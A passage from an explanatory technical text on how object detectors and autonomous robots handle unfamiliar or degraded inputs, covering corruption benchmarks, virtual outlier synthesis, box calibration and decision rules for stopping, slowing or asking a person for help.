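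Suppose 80% of the shapes in a training set are pedestrians and 20% are signposts. A predictor can reproduce these proportions by scoring "pedestrian" a constant 1.39 higher than "signpost". In a clear picture of a pedestrian, the features add another 3 to this difference, and the predictor is 99% confident that the shape is a pedestrian. If an unfamiliar picture activates the features only a tenth as strongly, they add 0.3 and the confidence is 84%. If the picture doesn't activate them, the confidence is 80%.

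The default prediction is therefore cautious only if the training data makes it cautious, as when all classes are equally common. If 99% of the training images show an empty road, the best guess without any information from the image is that the road is empty, with 99% confidence. A car with this default would be most dangerous when it recognised nothing, because it would then assume the road was empty.

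Kang and colleagues proposed to exploit the drift by choosing a training objective for which the safe answer is best when there is no information about the input. For example, a classifier could predict the score for each possible action, where a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess has an expected score of 0.1 − 3.6, or −3.5, so abstaining is better. As inputs become less familiar, the predicted scores should drift towards these averages and the system should start to abstain, even without training on outliers. This requires a strong enough drift, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was still 74% to 76% confident, on average, about photographs from other collections.

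Language models also have defaults, which developers can change with a few well-chosen examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and another group of colleagues studied language models fine-tuned on questions paired with example answers. Some of these questions concern facts that the model never learned in its original training. It cannot work out the answers, so the best it can do is imitate the kind of answer that such questions receive. The researchers found that the model later answers other unfamiliar questions in the same way.

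If the fine-tuning data gives a definite birth year for every obscure painter, for instance, the model learns to produce a plausible year whenever it does not recognise a name. If the answer to those questions is "I don't know", it learns to say that instead. This is a form of outlier exposure in which unfamiliar questions are the outliers and "I don't know" replaces the uniform distribution. It uses real questions of the kind users ask, which avoids the main weakness of static. But the developer must find out which questions the model cannot answer, because attaching "I don't know" to facts it does know would train it to withhold them.

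## What the evidence shows for object detectors

Most of the confidence measurements so far come from classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector can fail in more ways, because it can miss a pedestrian or draw a box around nothing as well as mistake a fallen ladder for a signpost. Researchers have studied these failures in two largely separate groups of tests. One degrades ordinary photographs and measures how much accuracy the detector keeps. The other shows the detector kinds of object it never learned and measures how well its scores separate them from familiar ones.

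### How corruption benchmarks work

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the method of ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, to detectors. Software adds corruptions such as sensor noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog and heavy JPEG compression to clean test photographs, each at five levels of severity. An extended version has 19 types of corruption, which turns the 5,000 COCO photographs that researchers usually test on into 475,000.

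Michaelis and colleagues found that standard detectors kept only 30% to 60% of their original performance on corrupted images. This retention is a detector's average score on all the corrupted images divided by its score on the clean ones. An ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 36.3 on clean COCO images and 18.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept about 50%.

The researchers' remedy was to stylise the training images. A style-transfer network repaints a photograph in the colours and textures of a painting but keeps the outlines of the objects. A detector that recognises dogs by their fur will perform worse when blur or snow hides the fur, so the researchers hoped that training on repainted images would make it rely more on shape. The table gives AP scores from their leaderboard, the *robust detection benchmark*. Cityscapes is a collection of street scenes from German cities.

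| Test images | Training images | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| COCO | Stylised | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |
| Cityscapes | Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4 |
| Cityscapes | Stylised | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4 |

On Cityscapes, the stylised images raised the corrupted score by 41% with almost no loss in the clean score. This is good evidence that altered training images can help with corruptions they do not imitate, since a painted street does not look like a noisy or blurred one. Retention, the ratio of corrupted to clean score, makes the COCO result look better than it is. Even if the corrupted score had stayed at 18.2, the lower clean score would have raised retention from 50.2% to 52.6%. Comparisons between detectors should therefore include the corrupted score as well as retention.

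The 2019 paper's title refers to winter driving, but these scores average results on snow, frost and fog with results on noise, blur and digital damage, so they do not show how much of the gain applies to weather.

### Unequal levels of severity

The amount of damage at a severity of 3 depends on the kind of degradation. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far 59 kinds of degradation change COCO photographs at each level. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the pixels differ more from the original. Converted to brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255, their PSNR figures imply that the mildest Gaussian noise changes a pixel by about 20 levels, while the most severe JPEG compression changes it by about 15.

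Pixel differences are also a poor guide to difficulty. The strongest "brightness" corruption changes pixels by about 86 levels, yet a person can still see most of the objects. Becker and colleagues therefore say their measurements record how strong a corruption is, and warn against using them to predict how much a detector's performance will drop.

Tests with the same name can also differ between benchmarks. "Gaussian blur" at level 1 visibly softens an image in the ImageNet-C version, but leaves it unchanged in a version from image-quality research. In the image-quality collection, five of the 24 distortions had no measurable effect at any level, and "linear contrast change" is severe at levels 1, 2 and 4 but mild at levels 3 and 5. A detector could look robust on such a benchmark because many of the images were barely altered.

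Elastic transformation, a corruption in the ImageNet-C family, penalises detectors for correct answers because it bends the image but leaves the labelled boxes where they were. If it moves a pedestrian 20 pixels to the side and the labelled box is 50 pixels wide, a perfect box around the pedestrian's new position overlaps the labelled one by 30 pixels out of a combined 70. The resulting IoU of 0.43 fails even the lenient threshold of 0.5. Becker and colleagues warn that low scores on this corruption partly reflect misplaced labelled boxes.

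The study tested four recent detectors and trained none of them on noise. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C corruptions generally lowered scores more than the distortions from image-quality research did. Simulated camera faults, such as memory errors and damaged sensors, often caused abrupt failures, whereas blur and noise lowered scores gradually. Retention figures are useful for comparing two detectors on the same images, but a gap between 90% retention on one benchmark and 50% on another may be due more to the benchmarks than to the detectors.

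### Blur and noise during training

Wu (2026), in *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors*, compared vehicle detectors trained with and without added blur and noise. The detectors use paired colour and infrared pictures taken by drones. Wu degraded the test pictures in six ways: blur, low light, noise, loss of the infrared picture, a shift of the infrared picture by 10 pixels, and a shift by 20 pixels.

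The baseline detector simply joins the features of the two pictures. Wu's detector, SAFER-DEIM, also calculates how well the two pictures agree and combines them based on the result. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The last column is the clean score multiplied by the retention.

| Detector | Blur and noise in training | Clean mAP | Average retention (%) | Implied mAP on degraded images |
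|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 75.5 | 87.9 | 66.4 |
| Baseline | Yes | 79.5 | 92.0 | 73.1 |
| SAFER-DEIM | No | 80.5 | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| SAFER-DEIM | Yes | 81.0 | 97.1 | 78.7 |

The baseline gained 6.7 points on degraded pictures, and about half of that came from its higher score on clean ones. Such a large improvement on clean pictures is surprising, because Chen and colleagues gained less than one point on clean COCO images by adding adversarial noise, and SAFER-DEIM gained only 0.5. The result comes from a preprint by one researcher, so it would be sensible to wait for someone to reproduce it.

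Four of the six degradations were absent from the added training noise, so this partly tests whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar degradations. Wu gives only the average retention after noisy training, but the scores for the untreated baseline allow a rough check. The baseline kept 90.1% of its clean score under blur and 88.5% under noise, so raising both to 100% would add only 21.4 points. The six retentions rose by about 24.4 points in total, so at least 3 points must have come from low light, a lost infrared picture or shifted pictures. If retention under blur and noise rose to a more realistic 97%, the other four gained a little over two points each on average. Some of the benefit probably carried over, though the lower limit is close to the random variation between training runs.

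SAFER-DEIM, trained without noise, beat the baseline trained with it. Its main advantage is a list of seven numbers that describe each pair of pictures, including how strongly the two are correlated and whether their fine details line up. From this list, the detector computes a value between 0 and 1 for each internal channel. The higher the value, the more the detector relies on a detailed combination of the pictures rather than their plain average. The mean value was 0.68 for clean pictures, 0.39 under noise and 0.22 when the infrared picture was missing.

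SAFER-DEIM responds to unreliable input more directly than noisy training does, because it measures a symptom of the problem, disagreement between two sensors, in every new picture. Wu also tried a version in which a small network estimated the uncertainty from the combined features. It kept 91.9% of its score on average, compared with 95.0% for SAFER-DEIM. Disagreement between sensors seems to be a better warning than a network's own estimate, at least for these faults. It would be less useful if dense fog degraded both pictures in similar ways.

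Wu also compared real pictures taken by day and at night, and SAFER-DEIM's advantage in retention almost disappeared. The baseline scored 78.0 by day and 71.5 at night, while SAFER-DEIM scored 83.2 and 76.8. SAFER-DEIM is clearly more accurate in both conditions, but it kept 92.3% of its day score at night, compared with 91.7% for the baseline. On the artificial degradations, its retention was 7.1 points higher than the baseline's. Night pictures make up about 40% of the collection, so night was probably not a new environment for either detector.

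### Real snow and rain

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever objects a user names. These detectors train on huge collections of images and text, which might help them cope with poor images. The researchers tested them on images they had blurred, pixelated, or distorted the way hot air does.

Pixelation shrinks an image and enlarges it again. At the third of five levels, each side shrinks to an eighth of its length, so a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 80 tall shrinks to 5 by 10 pixels before being enlarged. Detection scores began to fall at about this level. On pixelated COCO images, the score of the smallest YOLO-World detector fell from 37.5 to 5.3, or 14% of its original value. The largest GLEE detector kept 84% of its score.

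The most important factor was the backbone, the network that first processes the image. GLEE's smallest version, which uses an older convolutional backbone, kept 50% of its score, although it went through the same stages of training as the largest. Detectors with similar backbones kept similar shares of their scores even when the rest of their design differed. The amount of training data was only weakly related to the share kept. Pathak and colleagues think that training explicitly on noise would probably help more than ordinary training on more data, but they did not test this.

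The researchers used a language model to add phrases such as "in a low-resolution cityscape" to the image captions. This made little difference to the scores either, so the detectors could not use a warning in the prompt to compensate for missing detail.

Detectors also retained far more of their score on large objects and on images with only one or two objects. On the ODinW-13 benchmark, they kept about 60% of their score under heavy pixelation, nearly twice as much as on COCO. About half of ODinW-13's images contain a single object, compared with 12% of COCO's. When a pixelated image contained many objects, one detector drew a single large box around all of them. Detectors are therefore likely to do much worse at a busy crossing in the rain than their average retention suggests.

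In the most useful experiment on new environments, Pathak and colleagues trained a detector called GLIP-T on BDD-100K, a large collection of American street scenes in many kinds of weather. They either retrained the whole detector or froze it and trained a small set of added parts. They then tested it on other collections. One, DAWN, contains photographs of traffic in real bad weather, and another, Foggy Cityscapes, contains clear photographs with artificial fog added. The BDD-100K scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the scores on the other collections average over that threshold and stricter ones.

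| Test images | Before training | Whole detector retrained | Small added parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K, snow | 43.7 | 72.7 | 68.6 |
| BDD-100K, rain | 41.7 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| DAWN, snow | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39.8 |
| DAWN, rain | 40.5 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| DAWN, fog | 32.6 | 31.6 | 34.0 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 21.4 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| COCO | 46.6 | 3.0 | 33.4 |

Retraining raised the detector's score in BDD-100K's snow by 29 points, but it did not change the score in DAWN's snow and lowered the score in DAWN's rain. Most of what the detector learned was evidently specific to the BDD-100K pictures rather than about snow or rain in general. Its overall DAWN score still rose by 2.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with the scores for the separate kinds of weather. After retraining, the detector also lost almost all its ability to detect everyday objects in COCO.

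The added parts have 2.41 million trainable parameters, about 1% of the detector's total. They preserved more of what the detector had already learned and gave small gains in DAWN's snow, rain and fog. The experiment used real photographs instead of noise, so it doesn't directly test noisy training. But if training on real pictures of snow from one collection does not help in another, a developer has little reason to assume, without testing, that artificial snow will.

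Results on artificial fog also poorly predicted results on real fog. The retrained detector improved by 5.5 points on Foggy Cityscapes, where the fog is artificial, but lost a point on the real fog in DAWN. The gain may have come from training on more street scenes, since Foggy Cityscapes contains ordinary street scenes with fog added.

### Strange versions of familiar objects

A new environment may also contain familiar objects that look unusual, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume. *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation* (Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, 2020) describes an adversary that changes an object's appearance but not its pose or surroundings. One network extracts the shape of an object such as a bird, and another encodes the colours and textures of each body part as a list of numbers. The adversary adjusts these numbers to raise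 the detector's loss, and a third network draws the altered bird.

An unrestricted adversary could produce smears that no longer looked like a bird, so Shetty and colleagues limited it to mixing the appearances of real birds. It might combine the head of one with the wings of another. People can see its changes, unlike those of adversaries that alter single pixels, and human observers checked that the objects still belonged to their original class.

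Changing one object in each image lowered the score of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, by more than 20 mAP points. Fine-tuning the detector on images altered this way consistently improved its scores on COCO, VOC and BDD-100K, and on images from outside the training collection. But the altered objects keep their original labels (an altered bird is still labelled "bird"), so the training makes the detector more robust without training it to report lower confidence.

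Some of their examples show how confidence changes as an object becomes stranger. YOLOv3 detected a bird with a confidence of 0.89. As the adversary changed the bird's colours, this fell to 0.79, and then the detector switched to "dog" at 0.82. After further changes, its confidence in "dog" rose to 0.91, and it also detected a "frisbee" in a yellow patch on the bird's body, with a confidence of 0.76. In another image, confidence in a ball fell from 1.0 to 0.7 as the ball blended into the background, and then the detector no longer found it.

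A planner could have tracked the falling confidence in the ball only until the ball disappeared from the detector's output. In the bird example, a confidence threshold would have accepted both the dog and the non-existent frisbee. These examples show that a detector can assign high confidence to an object that is not there, but they don't measure how often such errors occur on the road, because an adversary selected the changes.

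### Virtual outliers for unknown objects

Developers need the detector to label objects outside the known classes as "unknown". To use outlier exposure, they would have to gather a large collection of strange objects and remove every known object from it. *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis), a 2022 paper by Xuefeng Du and colleagues, avoids this by creating artificial outliers from the detector's own features.

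The detector turns the contents of each box into a list of features, which it uses to compute the class scores. For each class, the method fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of the training objects. It draws many random points from this curve and keeps only the least likely. These points are the virtual outliers, and they do not correspond to any image. An added loss trains the detector to give virtual outliers a different uncertainty score from real objects.

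The score depends on a quantity called energy. If s_k is the detector's score for class k, then in its simplest form

E = −log Σₖ exp(s_k)

Suppose a detector gives two classes scores of 10 and 5 for one object, and 5 and 0 for another. Softmax gives both objects a confidence of 0.993 because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energies are about −10 and −5, because energy is higher when an object activates the known classes less strongly. This is useful because unfamiliar inputs tend to activate a network's features more weakly, as Kang and colleagues found.

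The virtual outliers lie close to the familiar data when there are many features. With two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical random point lies about 1.2 units from the centre of its class, and the least likely of 10,000 points lies about 4.3 units away. With 1,000 features, the distances are about 31.6 and 34, a difference of only 8%. Training on such points gives the detector a tight boundary around each class. Plain static is less useful for training because a network can recognise it too easily.

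But the boundary helps only if unknown objects fall outside it. A detector that learned to recognise signposts by their long, straight edges may give a ladder almost the same features. The ladder would then fall among the signposts in the feature space, and the detector would have no basis for marking it as unknown. Adding noise to the features cannot fix this, because the information needed to tell the two objects apart is already missing from them.

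Researchers usually report the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95. For detectors, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar objects pass as familiar, then count the unfamiliar objects that also pass. (Hendrycks and colleagues did the reverse. They required the system to catch 95% of outliers and counted the false alarms on familiar images, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

*Right-Sizing Confidence*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, reports an FPR95 of 49.02% for a detector trained with virtual outliers and 60.93% for one trained on outlier images from a generative network. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) reprints the work, and according to its abstract, the reduction for detectors was up to 9.36% compared with the best previous method. The gap in the summary is larger, at 11.9 points, so if both sources describe the same experiment,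 the generative network was not the strongest competitor.

The improvement is substantial, but the remaining error is high. Of every 100 unknown objects that the detector has put a box around, 49 would still pass as familiar, and the strict threshold would reject 5% of familiar objects. A planner that braked for every object labeled "unknown" would miss those 49 and often brake unnecessarily.

*Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) later used real objects instead of virtual ones, extracting unknown objects from ordinary videos to train the detector. This requires more data but avoids assuming that unknown objects resemble unlikely points on a bell curve.

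### Gaps in the tests for unknown objects

Tests of this kind usually show the detector photographs from another collection and treat everything in them as unknown. This works only if the photographs contain no known objects. Suppose a perfect detector draws 100 boxes on such photographs, and 10 of them surround pedestrians, a known class, left in by mistake. It would accept 95% of these pedestrians and so have an FPR95 of about 9.5%, despite making no mistakes about unknown objects. Training that made it less confident about pedestrians would improve its score by lowering this figure.

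Another problem is that the rate covers only the boxes a detector draws. Standard training treats anything unlabelled in the training photographs, including a ladder, as background. A detector that learns to ignore ladders will draw no box around one, and the test will not count the miss as an error. For a vehicle, ignoring a ladder could be more dangerous than calling it a signpost, since a planner would at least try to avoid a signpost.

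The same measure is also a poor guide to whether a detector reports objects that are not there. A test that uses only photographs of unknown objects would not catch the imaginary frisbee on the bird, because that error occurred in a picture of a known object. A developer who wants a cautious detector would have to separately measure false boxes on familiar scenes, false boxes on unfamiliar scenes, and missed objects.

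### Calibrating boxes

Calibration is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier. One common approach adapts expected calibration error by replacing accuracy with precision, the share of boxes that match a true object. The result depends on how much overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), counts as a match. For example, if a detector draws 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them reach an IoU of 0.5 but only 55 reach 0.75, the calibration error is zero at the first threshold and 0.25 at the second.

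A stricter version also accounts for box quality by comparing confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If those 80 boxes have an average IoU of 0.75, the target is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and the detector is overconfident by 0.2.

Neither version accounts for objects that the detector misses, because only the boxes it draws have a confidence. For example, on a street with 100 pedestrians, a detector might draw 100 boxes by day, each with a confidence of 0.9, and get 90 right. In fog, it might draw only 40 boxes, again with a confidence of 0.9, and get 36 right. Its calibration error would be zero in both conditions, but it would miss 10 pedestrians by day and 64 in fog. A vehicle therefore cannot tell from well-calibrated box confidences how many objects the detector has missed.

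A shift can also make the boxes less reliable without changing their number, and the calibration error then rises if confidence stays at 0.9. Retention is a ratio of two accuracy scores, so it cannot distinguish these cases. There is good reason to expect overconfidence under shift, since YOLOv3 detected a dog and a frisbee where there was a bird, and traffic-sign classifiers were poorly calibrated in heavy rain. But the experiments that train detectors on noise have not tested whether the noise reduces overconfidence.

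Loose wording makes this gap easy to overlook. Wu writes that SAFER-DEIM sometimes gives "marginally lower confidence" on easy pictures, but supports this with a fall of 0.3 to 0.5 points in mAP, which measures accuracy. The DeepLearning.AI summary similarly describes an AUC score as object-detection performance, although in tests for unknown objects the AUC measures how well the detector distinguishes them from familiar ones.

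The table below lists the main tests of noisy or altered training data for detectors, along with the experiment on real weather. The last column shows whether the researchers measured the detector's confidence for each comparison.

| Study | Noise or alteration in training | Test condition | Change in accuracy | Confidence measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | Boxes chosen by an adversary | Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +10.4 points over the best augmented rival at an IoU of 0.5 | No |
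| Det-AdvProp | Adversarial changes to pixels | Corrupted COCO images | +0.8 to +2.7 points | No |
| ARMOR | Random patches and black backgrounds | Cars with printed patches | Judged mainly by confidence | Yes, on real cars only; not calibration |
| Michaelis and colleagues | Stylised photographs | Corrupted COCO and Cityscapes images | +2.2 and +5.0 points | No |
| Shetty and colleagues | Objects with adversarial colours and textures | Standard and unfamiliar collections | Consistent gains | Only in single examples |
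| Wu | Random blur and noise | Six artificial degradations | About +6.7 points for the baseline | No |
| Pathak and colleagues | None; real street scenes | Real snow and rain in another collection | 0.0 and −4.1 points after full retraining | No |
| *VOS* | Unlikely points in feature space | Unknown objects | Judged mainly by false positives, 49.0% against 60.9% | Yes, as separation of known from unknown; not calibration |

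## From an uncertain prediction to a cautious action

A detector's uncertainty affects how a car drives only if the planner has a rule for turning probabilities into decisions. A standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that hitting an obstacle has a loss of 1,000, a needless stop has a loss of 1, and p is the probability of an obstacle ahead. The expected loss is 1,000p for driving on and 1 − p for stopping, so the car should stop whenever p exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

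If a predictor gives an obstacle a probability of 0.0001, the car drives on. If noisy training raises this to 0.02, the car stops, because the expected harm from driving on is now 20 times the harm from stopping. Suppose the predictor gives 0.02 for each of 10,000 unfamiliar scenes. If it is well calibrated, about 200 of them contain an obstacle, and stopping every time is sensible. But if all the scenes are harmless, the car stops 10,000 times unnecessarily, which is as bad as ten collisions. If fewer than ten of the scenes contain an obstacle, a car that never stops does better than one that always stops.

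Under this rule, an error in confidence matters only if it changes what the car does. Lowering the predicted probability of an obstacle from 0.9 to 0.6 makes no difference, because the car stops either way. But if the predictor gives a probability of 0.0001 for scenes in which two in every 1,000 contain an obstacle, the car drives on when it should stop. This error adds at most 0.0019 to the expected calibration error, so a predictor can have an excellent calibration score and still cause dangerous decisions.

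A car can also slow down, which is often a better response to vague doubt. Suppose slowing costs 0.2 and prevents 95% of collisions. Its expected cost is then 0.2 + 50p, which makes it the best choice when p is between about 0.0002 and 0.016. In 10,000 harmless scenes with p = 0.01, the car would slow down every time at a total cost of 2,000, a fifth of the cost of stopping every time.

### How low confidence can hide an obstacle

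Detectors usually discard boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5, to limit the number of false alarms that reach the planner. Lower confidence can therefore make a car less cautious. Suppose a detector that has never trained on overturned vehicles labels a trailer lying across the road "lorry" with a score of 0.8. Training on noisy data lowers the score to 0.3. The new score may be more accurate, but the detector now discards the box, and the car drives towards the trailer at full speed. If the planner had received the 0.3 as a probability, it would have stopped, because stopping becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.001.

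The problem arises because a class score combines doubt about whether an object is there with doubt about what it is. A detector might give the trailer probabilities of 0.3 for "lorry", 0.3 for "bus", 0.3 for "car" and 0.1 for "background". No class reaches 0.5, but the probability that something is there is 0.9, which is the number the planner needs. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 would keep the trailer but also many boxes that contain no object.

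One remedy is to give the detector a separate output for unknown objects, so that it reports a box even when it can't name the object inside. As the results for virtual outliers showed, this still misses many unknown objects, and it can't help with an object that the detector never puts a box around.

Another approach is to estimate occupancy. The system divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid, so it can detect an overturned trailer without recognising what it is. But occupancy estimates need careful thresholds too. A planner that treated every cell with a probability below 0.5 as empty could still drive into the trailer, and treating cells hidden by fog as empty would be even more dangerous.

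The planner can also switch to a fallback, such as slowing down or alerting a driver, when the system's inputs become unreliable. This can protect against objects that the detector has missed completely, but only if some part of the system detects that visibility has fallen.

### Steering away from disagreement

An early experiment with such a rule was a simulation by Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*. A robot had to reach a goal without hitting a single moving obstacle that stood for a pedestrian. At every step it considered 11 possible headings. Five networks, trained on different samples of the robot's experience, each predicted the probability of a collision 20 times for every heading, with dropout left on. The robot then chose the heading with the lowest value of

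200 × variance + 25 × mean + 2 × time to the goal

where the mean and variance are those of the 100 predicted collision probabilities. The variance is large when the networks disagree.

Suppose the direct route has a mean collision probability of 0.10 and a variance of 0.02, and takes 4 seconds. The mean adds 2.5 to its cost, the variance adds 4, and the time adds 8, for a total of 14.5. A detour has a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.001, and takes 5 seconds, so its cost is 1.25 + 0.2 + 10, or 11.45. The robot takes the detour. Without the variance term, the costs would be 10.5 and 11.25, and the robot would take the direct route.

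During training, the robot observed the obstacle accurately. For the tests, Lütjens and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a metre to the position and half a metre per second to the velocity, dropped 20% of the observations at random, or hid the position or velocity. They compared the robot with one trained the same way but without the variance term. The uncertainty in the table is the sum of the variances over all headings.

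| Observations of the obstacle | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the robot without the variance term |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

This is direct evidence that uncertainty in its predictions can make a robot behave more safely. But greater uncertainty did not always make it safer. Dropping observations raised uncertainty to five times its normal level without reducing collisions, although the robot without the variance term took longer to reach its goal.

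The result gives little support to noisy training, because the noise was only in the tests. The robot was cautious because noisy observations were unfamiliar and its networks' predictions about them differed. Had the networks trained on the same noise, their predictions would probably have differed less, and the robot would have been less cautious in response to it. Lütjens and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model to handle each of their test conditions, but argue that nobody can simulate every new situation in advance.

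In a less encouraging test, the robot had trained with obstacles that cooperated to avoid a collision and then met obstacles that did not. Its uncertainty did not rise significantly, even though the paper opens with the example of an uncooperative pedestrian. Cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away, so the uncooperative behaviour may not have been new to the networks. Another possible explanation is that this way of measuring uncertainty underestimates it.

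Caution can also hinder learning, because a robot that avoids everything uncertain never finds out whether a new route is safe. Lütjens and colleagues therefore started training with a negative weight on the variance, which rewarded the robot for trying uncertain actions, and gradually raised the weight to 200. In a difficult task with an obstacle close to the starting point, a robot trained with a constant weight failed to learn, and 80% of its runs ended in a collision.

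### Unfamiliar scenery and unfamiliar obstacles

A robot that slows down whenever its surroundings look new will often slow down unnecessarily. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has learned to drive in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. The new ceiling color makes the image unfamiliar but doesn't affect the risk of a collision.

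The method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of uncertain numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Because the network was trained only on familiar images, its reconstructions look familiar too. The system draws several reconstructions of each camera image and predicts the time to a collision from each one. The predictions hardly change if a black ceiling turns white in every reconstruction, but they differ if a traffic cone becomes a chair in one and bare floor in another.

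The robot asks a person for help when

μ − βσ < 2 seconds

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted time to a collision, and β controls how cautious the robot is. With β = 2, a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second give 3, and the robot drives on. If the standard deviation rises to 2 seconds, the result is 1 and the robot asks for help, although it still expects a collision no sooner than before.

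A simulated robot car trained among one set of objects, then drove in an environment that also had traffic cones, which it had never encountered. Reconstruction improved the trade-off between avoiding crashes and driving without help, at least when the car drove itself most of the time. In one example, uncertainty was low in the familiar scene and rose when a cone came into view.

McAllister and colleagues also used recordings from a small real car. They trained the networks on 53,018 short stretches of driving in one building and tested them on 29,138 from another building with different hallways, floors and walls. The table shows the percentage of crashes each method would have averted if the car drove itself 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The "unfamiliarity alone" method requests help whenever the autoencoder gives an image a low probability.

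| Method | 50% autonomous | 70% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity alone | 23.6 | 13.3 | 7.6 |
| One ordinary network | 85.3 | 73.9 | 50.7 |
| One ordinary network, with reconstruction | 87.5 | 76.1 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble | 89.6 | 81.7 | 65.2 |
| Ensemble, with reconstruction | 91.4 | 83.0 | 64.0 |

Asking for help based on unfamiliarity alone did worse than asking at random, since a car that asked at random half the time would avert roughly half of its crashes. Adding unfamiliarity to the ordinary network's rule also reduced the crashes averted at 90% autonomy from 50.7% to 7.6%. Methods that train a predictor to doubt anything unlike its training data could therefore recognise unfamiliar images correctly and still make a vehicle ask for help at the wrong moments.

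The ensemble brought the largest improvement at 90% autonomy, preventing 14.5 points more crashes than one network. Reconstruction added less than two points to the ensemble's result at lower levels of autonomy and slightly reduced it at 90%. For all these figures, the researchers assumed that a person who is asked for help always prevents the crash. They applied the rules to driving they had already recorded, so no car used them to avoid an obstacle during this test.

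### Learning which action is cautious

Developers chose a cautious action or a penalty for these robots. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to make an agent (a system that learns from rewards which actions to choose) discover for itself which actions are cautious. In their simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 point for naming it correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25 points. An agent that can accurately estimate its chance of being right should therefore ask for help whenever its best guess has less than a 25% chance.

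The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward for each action. All the networks learned that asking for help earns 0.25, but when shown a picture of a boot, they disagreed about the rewards for naming digits. An algorithm called k-of-N then drew N of the networks at random, selected the k that predicted the lowest rewards for the agent's current choices, and used those k to improve the choices. It repeated this 100 times. Suppose four networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for answering "7". Answering "7" is better than asking for help if the agent goes by the average, 0.625, but worse if it goes by the lowest prediction. The most cautious version used only the network with the lowest prediction out of 20.

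On images of real digits, all the agents were right 96% to 99% of the time, and the most cautious one asked for help on at most 2% of images. The table shows how often it asked for help on pictures of clothing and letters.

| New images | Choices optimised for all images together | Choices optimised for one image at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |

An agent that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing. The cautious agent did much better when it handled images one at a time, because the algorithm could then pick the networks with the lowest predictions for each image. Most of the letters it didn't ask for help with, such as "O" and "S", resembled digits.

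A harder task shows why truthful probabilities may not be enough. There is no help, and the reward for naming the digit a correctly is a + 1, while the penalty for naming it wrongly is (a + 2)/9. If all ten digits are equally likely, every answer has the same expected reward:

0.1 × (a + 1) − 0.9 × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1

An agent that gave each digit a probability of 0.1 and maximised its expected reward would have no reason to prefer "0", which risks a penalty of 0.22, to "9", which risks 1.22. To be cautious here, an agent needs a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The agents that planned for the worst networks tended to choose lower digits for pictures of clothing. In another version, asking for help earned a small reward if a signal showed that help was available and a heavy penalty if not. The agents essentially never asked when help was unavailable.

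The last task was a simple driving game on a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost 2 for each space in a ditch. If it hit an obstacle, it lost points equal to twice its speed. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues put them on the road, the cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents slowed down because some of the networks had extended the penalty for hitting obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road, and a cautious agent gives weight to the most pessimistic networks' predictions.

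In one of these experiments, the researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training rewards, so that the agent needed many examples to learn that asking for help always gives about the same reward. With training on only 1% of the digits, planning for the worst did not produce caution, because the networks hadn't learned that help was reliable. An agent has to know a safe option well before it can choose it over a doubtful one. With 10% of the digits, planning for the worst produced even more caution than with the full set.

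The method is still far from practical. It requires thousands of networks and a complete list of possible situations. It also assumes the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is unsure only about the rewards, whereas a driver on snow is mainly unsure about what the car will do.

### Assuming too much noise

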